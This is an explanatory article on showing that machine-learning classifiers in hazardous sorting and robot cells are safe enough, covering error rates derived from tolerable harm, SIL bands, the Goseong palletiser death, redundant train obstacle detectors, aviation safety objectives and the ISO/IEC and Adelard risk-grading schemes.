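# Safety assurance for machine-learning systems that sort and handle hazardous things

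## How a sorting error injures someone

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a machine's chance of hurting someone is acceptably low, both before it goes into use and for as long as it runs. Engineers developed its methods on aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, uses these as standard examples of safety-critical systems. A safety-critical system is any system whose failure can harm its users, the public or the environment.

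Some of these systems now contain a learned classifier, which is software that learns its sorting rule from labelled examples, such as X-ray images with and without a knife. In older software, a programmer wrote the rule. Operators use learned classifiers on radioactive waste, medicines, baggage and warehouse goods, where a wrong classification can injure someone.

The machine works in four steps. A sensor, such as a camera, an X-ray scanner or a radiation detector, turns the item into data. A classifier turns the data into a score, for example between 0 and 1, for how closely the item resembles the hazardous examples in its training set. A decision threshold turns the score into a yes or no. If the threshold is 0.3, every item that scores 0.3 or more counts as hazardous. Finally, the machine acts on the item by diverting it with a flap, gripping it with an arm or letting the belt carry it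 on. Only this last step can injure someone directly, but an error in any earlier step can cause the injury. A dirty lens, a poor classifier or a badly chosen threshold can each cause the same wrong movement.

### Three routes to injury

A sorting error can injure someone when a system classifies a hazardous item as harmless. In airports, scanners examine checked bags, and software flags those that may contain explosives. A bag that scores below the threshold for flagging goes into the hold. If it contains a bomb, the bomb can later injure people who had no contact with the scanner.

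The machine can also fail to detect a person in its path. Palletising robots lift boxes off a conveyor and stack them on pallets, and workers sometimes step into the space where the arm swings. The harm is immediate, and it can happen even when the boxes hold something harmless, such as vegetables.

A sorting error can also injure someone by sending a safe item to the wrong person. Hospital pharmacies use machines that pick packs of medicine and send them out for particular patients. A machine can identify a blood thinner correctly but match it to the wrong name, and a drug that protects one patient can make another bleed dangerously.

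The same terms apply to all of these cases. A miss, or false negative, is a hazardous item or a person that the system treats as harmless or absent. In the pharmacy, the hazardous item is the pack on its way to the wrong patient. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless item that the system treats as hazardous, such as a suitcase sent for a hand search or a shadow that makes the arm stop. The operating point is the score threshold at which the system acts. It sets the balance between misses and false alarms, because a lower threshold catches more hazards but also stops more harmless items. Prevalence is the share of items in the stream that are hazardous, and it can differ greatly between sites that use the same machine.

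### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

The most familiar measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of items it sorts correctly, but accuracy is nearly useless for rare hazards.

Suppose a sorting line handles 10,000 items a day, every day of the year, and 1 item in 1,000 is hazardous. Its classifier catches 99% of the hazardous items and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented but plausible. Ten hazardous items arrive each day, and the classifier misses an average of 0.1 a day, or about 36 a year. It also flags about 200 of the 9,990 harmless items each day. Someone therefore has to deal with about 210 flagged items a day, of which about 10, or fewer than 1 in 20, are hazardous.

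That last figure follows from a general rule. If *p* is the prevalence of hazards, *s* is the share of hazards that the machine catches and *f* is the share of harmless items that it flags, then the share of flags that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *p* = 0.001, *s* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.02, this is 4.7%. Harmless items outnumber hazards by 999 to 1, so even a 2% error rate on them produces far more false flags than real ones.

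This machine is 98.0% accurate. Without the sensor and classifier, the belt would carry everything through, including 3,650 hazards a year, yet accuracy would rise to 99.9% because 9,990 of every 10,000 items are harmless.

Prevalence makes matters worse for anyone who relies on the one figure. Here is the same classifier, with the same threshold, on three different streams:

| Hazardous items in the stream | Accuracy | Misses a year | False alarms a day | Flags that are real hazards |
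|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98.0% | 365 | about 198 | 1 in 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.0% | about 36 | about 200 | 1 in 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.0% | about 4 | about 200 | 1 in 203 |

Accuracy stays the same while the number of misses changes a hundredfold. The last column also matters, because a person who opens two hundred harmless bags for each dangerous one has good reason to start expecting every bag to be harmless, and many designs rely on that person to catch the machine's errors.

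Accuracy can also be higher at the worse of two settings on the same machine. Suppose a lower threshold catches 99.9% of the hazards and flags 10% of the harmless items. Misses fall from about 36 a year to about 4, but false alarms rise to about 1,000 a day and accuracy drops to 90%. Which setting is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and accuracy counts both errors equally.

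Even the 99% detection rate can mislead, because it is an average over every kind of hazard in the test. If nine in ten hazards are easy to detect and the classifier catches all of them, it can miss one in ten of the hard ones and still reach 99% overall. If the hard ones are also the ones that kill people, that 10% miss rate matters most, and the average doesn't show it.

### From a miss rate to "safe enough"

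How many of the thirty-six misses a year injure someone depends on what happens to each item next. How many injuries are too many is a separate question, and safety engineers have terms for both.

The National Academies committee, adapting an international guide for writers of standards, treats risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, so a reactor meltdown and a run of moderate car crashes can be compared on the same scale. Tolerable risk is the likelihood of a given harm that a regulator or society accepts in return for an activity's benefits. The committee calls a system safe if its risk is below that level. A safe system can therefore still carry some risk, but someone must set the tolerable level before any system can be called safe. The level depends on the setting and differs for the same aircraft between commercial and military service. The committee adds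 that setting the level too high gets people hurt, while setting it too low keeps useful machines from being introduced. To show what the older methods have achieved, it cites the airlines' figure for 2022, at which a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

A safety function prevents injury, for example by stopping a robot arm when a person enters its cell. Most of a sorting machine's functions are not safety functions. Finding the next box is a production function, and when it fails the usual result is a dropped box. The same camera can serve either purpose, and the amount of proof it needs depends on which one it serves. A classifier that mistakes one carton for another may cost money, but the same error rate can lead to a death if the classifier's output is the only thing that stops the arm.

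A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting matters because, as the committee observes, the method works when the machine operates in conditions like those its designers considered, and a learned classifier can do badly when its inputs drift from its training examples.

Learned classifiers also fit awkwardly into functional safety, the established discipline, which deals with faults and failures such as a broken wire or a stuck relay. A classifier can miss a hazard even when every part works. As a complement, the committee points to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers the risks that arise when a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities or a foreseeable misuse. Finding no defect in a machine therefore does not show that it was fit for its task.

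### The pepper plant at Goseong

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. The robot lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets. Its arm pressed him against the conveyor belt and crushed his face and chest.

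The police first thought that the sensor had recognised the worker as a box and that the gripper had then picked him up. Asia Business Daily used that theory in its headline the next day, *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. News agencies also reported it abroad. AFP wrote that the machine had apparently malfunctioned and identified the man as a box, in a story that The Korea Times ran as *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023).

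A day later the police account had changed. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the local head of investigations, Kang Jin-gi, said the machine only picks up boxes and puts them on pallets, and is not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence. A second police official, who would not give his name, said the robot's sensors detect boxes, and security video showed the man moving near it with a box in his hands. The box had probably set the arm off. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," he said. The Associated Press report in The Star, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), added that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine.

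The later version deserves more weight because it rests on video that the first reports do not mention and on what the sensor was for. However, it is still an early statement by an anonymous official, who qualified it with "likely". Neither the Korean nor the English-language press appears to have reported the outcome of the investigation, so the cause remains only probable.

Even a published outcome might not have helped much, because criminal investigators look for guilt. After a worker at the Korean company Maeil Dairies died in a conveyor-belt accident, prosecutors found too little evidence to charge the chief executive under the country's law on serious accidents. Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges* describes the conclusion as one of worker negligence. An engineer can learn almost nothing from that conclusion about which protection was lacking.

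The first version of the Goseong story is still in circulation. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that involve artificial intelligence, still described a robot that "failed to differentiate" the man from the boxes (*Incident 599*). The entry rests on two newspaper reports of the original theory. An automatic classification lists AI as the main cause and files the death under "lack of capability or robustness", so a count of classifier accidents based on such a catalogue will include this one. The story may have persisted for a psychological reason. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes a study of 164 people, which found that people tend to blame a robot for a workplace accident only if they believe it to be autonomous.

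### A classification error or a missing safeguard?

If the second police account is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, which was its job. A better box detector would have detected the same box, perhaps sooner. The system as a whole missed a person, since the arm moved as though nobody was there, but no classifier made an error. The failure was the lack of an effective safety function between the man and the arm, such as a fence with a gate that cuts the power when it opens, or an isolated power supply. None of the news reports describes the plant's fencing or explains whether the man had bypassed existing protection.

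A tired or hurried technician will some day carry a box near a machine that reacts to boxes, so "human error" does not settle the point either. A safety function exists so that such a slip stops the machine instead of injuring someone. This case is difficult, though, because a technician checking whether a sensor works may need the machine live, which is when cutting the power is least convenient.

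An older accident in Australia shows the same mechanism, although the account does not mention a robot mistaking a man for a box. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes the death of a machine operator at a fertiliser factory. He accidentally tripped a light sensor, and the arm of a robot palletiser moved and trapped him against steel rollers. The power was on. A gate added to the perimeter fence after the robot went into service had no guarding, and a person could squeeze through a gap in the fence without setting off any safety device. Closing the gap or isolating the power supply would probably have saved him.

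Robots have injured people who entered their working range since at least 1984. That year an experienced die-cast operator walked into the range of a running robot, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the machine pinned him against a steel pole. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), a warning from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, notes that he had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks before. In 2002 a transfer robot at a Korean factory stopped, and a worker stepped between two presses to check a position sensor on one of them. The robot suddenly moved again and struck his head. *재해사례연구 기계분야*, a Korean case study of the accident, recommends measures such as locking off the main power before any inspection, fencing the robot in, and fitting the entrance with an interlock that stops the robot when someone goes through, but it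 does not recommend more accurate sensing.

In September 2026 another man died after an accident with a palletising robot in Goseong county, this time at a food factory run by an affiliate of the Ottogi company. According to the company, as reported in *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사* (이, 2026), workers had stopped the robot to deal with a problem during a test. The crew was then moved out and the robot was restarted, but nobody had noticed that a contractor's employee was still inside, tidying goods on a pallet. *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (서울신문, 2026) reports that he was under the robot for an inspection and that a colleague restarted it, believing he had come out. Police and the labour ministry are still investigating. The two accounts differ on what he was doing, but in both the fatal error was a person's mistaken belief that everyone was out.

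Classification errors are still dangerous in particular places. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes traditional industrial robots, which work in cages, from newer designs that share a space with people, as in a warehouse. A fence protects workers even when the classifier is wrong. Without one, safety may depend on the machine recognising people, so a single miss can injure someone. The headline about the man and the box was probably wrong about the machine at Goseong, but a machine with no fence and a learned detector could cause the accident it described.

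People who build, buy and regulate such machines disagree about what should justify trusting one. Some would calculate the classifier's maximum acceptable miss rate from the amount of harm society tolerates. Others would prefer not to trust the classifier at all, and would rely on conventional protection such as fences, interlocks and power cut-offs to keep people safe when it errs. Advocates of the safety case want an assessor to judge a whole argument that includes both the miss rate and the fence as evidence. Under a comparative standard, a machine may take over a job once it performs as well as the people who now do it. Many operators would keep a person checking the machine's output, assuming that the person will notice when it is wrong.

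## Deriving an acceptable error rate from tolerable harm

Functional-safety engineers first decide what rate of serious injury is tolerable. They then list what else has to go wrong for a classifier's error to cause such an injury, and work back to the highest error rate the classifier may have. They compare its actual performance with that limit only at the end.

Starting from tolerable harm makes a team write down an acceptable error rate before it knows whether its product can meet it, and an inspector can later hold the team to that number. A team that starts from the classifier's score will probably think 99% is good after spending a year raising it from 95%. The method also puts different technologies on one scale. A light beam, a pressure mat and a camera with a learned detector can all stop a robot arm, and the person in the cell faces the same injury whichever one fails. Because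 the calculation covers the whole chain of events, it also shows where risk is easy to reduce. Halving the number of times people enter the cell protects them as much as halving the miss rate, and may only require moving a control panel outside.

### Bands of dangerous failure

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a safety function in frequent or continuous use, each level covers a range of rates of dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to prevent injury, as when a relay welds shut and keeps the power on. A relay that fails open and stops the arm unnecessarily doesn't count. Machine builders often use ISO 13849-1, which has five performance levels, also defined by dangerous failures per hour.

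| Dangerous failures an hour | SIL | Performance level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | none |

The highest rate in the SIL 3 band, 10⁻⁷ an hour, is one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years of continuous running. Each level also sets requirements for how engineers design, document and check the function, so a low enough failure rate alone doesn't qualify a function for the level.

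Most industrial robots need safety functions with fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour (performance level d or SIL 2), according to *The dual aspects of robot safety* (Brandt, 2023), an article first published on the blog of the robot maker Universal Robots. The limit applies to the whole function, so if a scanner beside the robot triggers the stop, the failure rates of the scanner and the robot's stopping circuit are added together. A scanner with 7 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour and a robot with 4 × 10⁻⁷ would each pass alone, but their total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ exceeds the limit. A learned detector in the same chain would have to fail rarely enough to keep the total under the limit.

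### A robot cell worked backwards

Take a robot cell without a fence, in which a learned detector must stop the arm whenever a person comes in. The inputs here are invented. The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁵ serious injuries a year, which means one a year across 100,000 such cells. People enter the cell 2,000 times a year. If the detector misses someone, there is a 50% chance that the arm moves toward that person, and then a 20% chance that the person cannot get out of the way. The permitted miss probability is the tolerable rate divided by everything else in the chain:

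10⁻⁵ / (2,000 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per entry

The detector can therefore miss at most one entry in 20 million. At one entry an hour, that is 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, which falls in the SIL 3 band. A detector that catches 99% of people would miss 20 entries a year, leading to about two serious injuries. Its miss rate is 200,000 times the acceptable rate for this cell.

The result depends on the guesses used to calculate it. If nobody could escape the arm, the permitted probability would drop to 10⁻⁸, on the border of SIL 4. If a slower arm let all but 2% of people escape, it would rise to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is SIL 2. Slowing the arm would therefore relax the requirement on the detector by a factor of ten.

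With ten times as many entries in the same working hours, the detector may miss no more than one entry in 200 million, so it has to be ten times better at recognising each person. The hourly rate is still 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the band is still SIL 3, so someone who looked only at the band would not notice the stricter requirement.

The multiplication also assumes that the chances are independent, which they may not be. For example, a man crouching behind a pallet is probably both harder to see and slower to get away.

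### Why classifier errors fit the bands badly

Engineers disagree about whether a figure such as 5 × 10⁻⁸ justifies putting a classifier in a SIL band. The bands describe random hardware failures. Identical relays, for example, fail at different and unpredictable times, so a rate per hour describes them well. For mistakes in design and software, engineers follow prescribed development methods instead.

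A classifier's errors look more like software mistakes, because once training has ended, the same image always produces the same output. If the detector misses a man kneeling in grey overalls today, it will miss him in the same pose and light tomorrow, regardless of how many hours it has run.

A classifier that always gives the same response to the same image can still have a failure rate, because the images arrive at random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a classifier's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. This definition is sound, but it makes the rate depend on where the classifier is used. If a detector misses every kneeling person and nobody else, its miss probability is 0.01% in a plant where 1 person in 10,000 enters kneeling, but 5% in a plant where maintenance crews kneel on 1 entry in 20. A relay's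 failure rate would be the same in both plants, as long as the temperature and load stayed within its limits.

Robot engineers normally distinguish between what Brandt calls sensitivity, the force needed to make the robot stop, and reliability, the likelihood that the stopping function works. He says that whether a robot is sensitive enough for its job is close to a yes-or-no matter, and that the hourly failure rate measures only reliability. A learned detector blurs this distinction because it may be sensitive enough for one person but not for the next. Its camera, processor and wiring could all meet SIL 3 while the software misses one person in a hundred.

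Brandt also explains why the most sensitive setting may not be the safest. He imagines two otherwise identical robots, one that stops at a force of 1 newton and one that stops at 50. Neither would hurt anyone, but a loose cable can stop the more sensitive one, and workers who lose production to such stops have a motive to bypass the safety function. The same probably holds for a detector's operating point, since the extra false alarms at a low threshold may lead someone to switch the detector off. The calculation for the robot cell does not account for this.

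### An obstacle detector for driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies the whole derivation to a learned detector on a freight train that runs at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board. The hazard is a missed obstacle. The paper takes 10⁻⁷ misses an hour, the upper edge of the SIL 3 band, as tolerable because a freight train's collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train's. Railway standards do not yet contain an official figure for driverless trains on open track, so the target is based on earlier risk studies.

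The design relies on redundancy. Each detection module has two channels, one with conventional image-processing software and the other with a neural network. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, and the two exchange no data. A voter, a component that compares their outputs, reports an obstacle if either channel does. If both channels detect an obstacle but disagree about its distance, the voter reports the shorter distance, and if they contradict each other for long, it reports a fault. The complete system has three of these modules and another voter that brakes the train unless all three agree. Leaving aside voter faults, which hardly affect the result, the system misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

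The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle or a badly degraded image appears twice a day. The two channels of a module then both miss the same obstacle in 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of cases. The table continues this multiplication, and its rows for one channel and two modules give the results for smaller systems with the same inputs.

| System | Share of obstacles missed | Misses an hour | Compared with the 10⁻⁷ target |
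|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 33,000 times too high |
| One module | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times too high |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | twice too high |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |

Gleirscher and colleagues gave 6 × 10⁻⁵ for a single module, which does not match their inputs. A longer report later that year, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), gives the corrected figure of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The mistake does not affect the final result. By calculation, six mediocre detectors do better than SIL 4 requires, although the researchers claim only SIL 3.

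The 4% is an estimate, not a measurement, because this detector is still a design. The researchers inferred from published results that the error rates of today's image classifiers do not fall below about 2%, asked railway experts whether their inputs were plausible, and cited a 2018 comparison of neural networks that supports a figure near 4%.

Peleska and colleagues discuss two ways to estimate how often a real network misses obstacles. One is to show it many independent images of obstacles and count the misses. They calculate that testers need 367,702 images to be 99.9% confident that a true rate near 4% is no more than 0.1 percentage points above the measured rate. They don't trust counting alone, though, because images that look varied to a person may all exercise the same parts of the network.

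Their alternative first sorts the images in which the network detects an obstacle into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without changing the network's output at any point. Testers then draw obstacle images at random until every class has come up at least once, and repeat this many times. Next they suppose that there is one more kind of obstacle, which the network always misses, and calculate how many draws would almost certainly include an example. If none appears in that many draws, they conclude that the set of classes is complete.

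That conclusion covers only hidden kinds of obstacle that are at least as common as the testers supposed. Testers would need about a million draws to see a one-in-a-million kind once, compared with about 100 for a kind that makes up 1% of obstacles. The method also depends on an image collection that resembles the real track.

### Can six channels fail independently?

Multiplying the channels' miss rates is valid only if the channels fail independently, meaning that when one channel misses an obstacle, the next is no more likely to miss it too.

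Two things threaten this assumption. The first is that fog, snow or a sandstorm can blind every camera at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protections. The researchers expect at least one channel to detect the problem, because fog produces a run of identical, shapeless images and snow produces something like white noise. The train then makes an emergency stop. The second threat is that two channels may evaluate images in similar ways. To check for this, an algorithm finds the pixels that decided each channel's output, and a chi-squared test, a standard test for statistical association, compares the two channels over many images. If the test finds an association, the developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure.

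This check seems too weak for how much depends on it. Two channels can rely on different pixels and both miss a dark branch at dusk, because the branch is hard for any camera to pick out. Suppose 5% of obstacles are hard in this way, and each channel misses 80% of them but catches all the others. Each channel still misses 4% overall, but all six miss 1.3% of obstacles at the same time. The hazard rate is then about 10⁻³ an hour, roughly ten thousand times the target. In a milder case, where 10% of obstacles are hard and each channel misses 40% of those, the rate is 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, still 340 times the target.

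With two obstacles a day, the system meets its target only if all six channels fail together on fewer than about 1 in 830,000 obstacles. The pixel test compares the two channels inside a module, but the researchers assume that the three modules fail independently because each would have different training and software. All six channels also use cameras, and the researchers recommend adding other kinds of sensor, such as radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ is a best case until someone tests the channels together on the same difficult obstacles.

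Existing railway rules do not allow the multiplication either. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway electronics, allows engineers to claim this benefit from redundancy only against random hardware faults. Peleska and colleagues therefore propose to certify the detector using ISO 21448 and ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, since both allow for the errors that remain after imperfect training. However, UL 4600 contains no SIL failure rates, so the SIL 3 claim means that a calculated rate is below 10⁻⁷, not that the detector has been certified to SIL 3.

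The design achieves its low miss rate at the expense of more needless stops, because any one of the six channels can brake the train. If each channel independently saw an obstacle in 1% of clear images, at least one would raise a false alarm in almost 6% of them. Peleska and colleagues suggest that, once the individual channels improve, a two-out-of-three vote among modules could replace the requirement that all agree.

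### Aviation's safety objectives

Civil aviation limits the probability of a failure according to how severe its effects would be. Engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail, judge the worst credible effect of each failure, and look up the limit for that severity. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, calls these limits quantitative safety objectives. Each objective is the highest acceptable average probability of the failure, usually per flight hour. It is 10⁻³ for a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, and 10⁻⁹ for a failure that could bring down an airliner. Engineers then divide each objective among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would cause the large one.

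Hardware receives a share of this allowance, but software does not. The guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities because a programming error is a mistake to find and remove. Developers instead receive a development assurance level, which rises with the severity of the possible failure and sets how rigorous their work must be.

Pai proposes giving a learned component both a development assurance level and a share of the numerical objective. He expects regulators to require this, and a 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, suggests they will. He contributes a method for converting the share into a miss rate for the neural network.

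His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera looks ahead, a neural network searches each image for the sign, and a simple rule confirms a sighting if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of 12 images. The number of images depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 66 metres to stop. The network must detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away, so it has little more than a second before the pilot must be warned.

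A missing warning counts as a minor failure, since the pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway. Based on the objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, the fault tree allows the learned component 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation, or 1 in 5,000. The system misses a sign if the network fails on at least 7 of the 12 images. If the network misses each image independently with probability *p*, the probability of missing the sign is the sum of C(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ for *k* from 7 to 12, where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires the network to miss no more than 10% of images. At 10%, the probability of missing the sign is about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

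A network that is wrong on one image in ten can therefore satisfy a one-in-5,000 objective. The acceptable error rate also depends on the confirmation rule. The network could miss about 17.7% of images if 5 sightings were enough, but only about 8.7% if 7 were required. A laxer rule would also let through more false warnings. Pai leaves these for later work and concedes that omitting them makes his requirements too optimistic.

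The assumption of independence is even less realistic here than on the railway. Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light, so a network that misses one will probably miss the next. In the worst case, it would miss every image of 1 sign in 10 and no image of the others, which would meet the 10% requirement but miss signs at 500 times the permitted rate. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but answers that the formula serves only to set the requirement and that developers must verify the finished component on real, correlated sequences. The per-image figure is a useful target for training, and Pai's answer works provided that developers verify the rate of missed signs as well as the rate of missed images.

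The high acceptable error rate also depends on the pilot watching for the sign. If nobody were watching, a missed warning would be more serious than a minor failure, and the same method would require a much better detector.

### Comparing 97% with one in a billion

The National Academies committee uses two numbers to illustrate the gap between machine learning and safety engineering. It writes that the best image classifier labels 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, while a safety-critical system commonly needs an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The committee writes the second figure as 99.9999999%, as if the two were on the same scale.

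The 97.0% and the 10⁻⁹ are not directly comparable. The 97.0% is a share of images. The committee gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹, but in aviation one in a billion is a limit per flight hour on failures that could destroy the aircraft. Converting an error rate per image into an injury rate per hour requires knowing how many images the machine processes, how many of them determine an action, how often a hazard is present and what other safeguards could prevent an error from injuring someone. A detector that processes ten images a second with a 3% error rate makes more than 1,000 errors an hour, yet all of them may be harmless.

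The 97.0% is also a poor measure of the component. It comes from Tan and Le's 2019 paper on EfficientNet networks, and it is the share of photographs whose correct label was among the network's five best guesses. The first guess was right about 84% of the time. Many of the errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would not matter on a factory floor, and the benchmark does not test whether a network can spot a person behind a pallet.

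The committee's conclusion is better supported than its comparison. The committee argues that better learning alone will not reach the required error rate and that engineers must close the gap through the design of the whole system, for example by adding sensors or using a classifier that flags uncertain classifications. The rail and aviation examples support this conclusion, since each design tolerates a classifier that is often wrong.

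The size of the gap depends on the machine. A 3% miss rate would be 600,000 times too high in the robot cell if a single image decided each entry. On the taxiing aircraft, with twelve images and an attentive pilot, the same rate would be a third of the maximum Pai allows.

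## Letting conventional protection carry the safety

In the robot cell, a fence with an interlocked gate would make the detector's miss rate almost irrelevant, because opening the gate would stop the arm whether or not the camera detected anyone. Engineers who favour this approach use learned components for production work, such as finding and sorting items, and rely on devices that do not learn to prevent injuries.

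Much of the case for conventional protection rests on existing evidence. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study by Siemens engineers, quotes the company's figures for a conventional emergency stop. A safety controller reads the button and opens two contactors, heavy switches that disconnect the motor. The whole chain has a dangerous failure rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, or one failure in about 15,500 years of continuous running. The unfenced robot cell could tolerate a rate about seven times higher. Engineers can calculate the emergency stop's failure rate from failure data for the parts, without knowing who will press the button or what they will be wearing.

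A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, has a similar advantage. It stops the machine when anything solid breaks a beam, including a man kneeling in grey overalls, whom a learned detector might miss every time.

Separation also makes the learned component easier to improve. As long as the classifier cannot interfere with the protection, a team can retrain it every week without having to show again that the machine is safe. The team can also set the classifier's operating point to suit production, because the protection prevents injury even when the classifier misses a hazard.

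### How TR 5469 grades uses of AI

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have turned this idea of separation into a classification. Their technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) advises developers who want to use AI in or around a safety function. It notes that the mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

The first criterion is how close the AI is to the safety function. The classification has six usage levels, shown here with invented examples from a sorting line.

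| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A learned detector stops the arm when a person comes in |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but without automatic decisions | Software looks for signs of wear in a light curtain's signals |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the code that stops the arm |
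| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the code that reports faults to a technician |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A camera slows the arm when people are near, so the light curtain has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A classifier chooses which box to lift inside a fenced cell |

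The technology's class then depends on how well engineers can verify it. For Class I, the existing standards are enough. For Class II, they are enough only when combined with additional methods. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. One component can contain elements of several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

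From level A1 to level C, a Class II technology must meet extra requirements, and ISO/IEC knows of no adequate way to use a Class III technology. At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class, even if the system keeps learning while it runs. The other levels allow only training completed in advance. A deep network that nobody can verify may therefore be used to choose boxes behind the fence, but not as the detector that stops the arm.

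A developer who claims level D has to show that the machine-learning software is separate from the safety function. If the box-picking software can change the arm's speed limit or delay the signal from the gate, it can affect the safety function and belongs at a higher level.

TR 5469 offers guidance, and its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will set requirements in Part 1, with guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. The scope of Part 1 includes conventional safety functions that protect people from a system that uses AI, according to DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*. DIN still listed this part as a project in May 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial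 intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. A manufacturer that wants to put a learned detector in a safety function therefore appears to have no finished general standard to follow.

### Adelard's two risk tables

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned its own plan for dealing with the gap from Adelard, a safety consultancy. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems*, completed in March 2026, uses two tables to grade the risk of an AI component. In the first, the grade depends on how much the component can do without a person.

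| | Informative | Advisory | Limited control | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | Low | Low | Medium | High |

These grades are only relative. Adelard points out that even an advisory system could pose a high risk if it misled operators during a critical decision.

The second table combines the effect of a failure on the plant's safety functions with the chance that anyone would notice it.

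| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if a conventional monitor or a person would notice it at once or soon afterwards. An undetectable failure is often a plausible but wrong output, and it may stay hidden until it begins to harm other parts of the plant.

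When a sorting classifier misses a hazardous item, the failure usually belongs in the lower row, because the item travels down the belt with the harmless ones and nothing looks wrong. A second sensor that measures something else, such as weight or radiation, can expose the error. This moves the failure into the upper row and lowers the grade by one step, from high to medium or medium to low.

Neither table includes how often the component fails. Adelard left frequency out of the second one because it is hard to determine, especially for inputs unlike the training data, and because it can change whenever developers retrain the model. This omission conflicts with the method of working back from tolerable harm, which requires a frequency. It also means a classifier that misses 20% of hazards gets the same grade as one that misses 0.001%. A regulator can use the tables to decide where to look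 hardest, but not to establish that a particular machine is safe enough.

Adelard would introduce AI into nuclear plants in stages:

- Operators would begin with components that have little or no effect on safety, such as software that predicts when a pump needs maintenance.
- They would then use AI in safety-related functions if conventional devices can keep it within bounds. Guards set hard limits on what the component can make the plant do, and monitors check its decisions and intervene.
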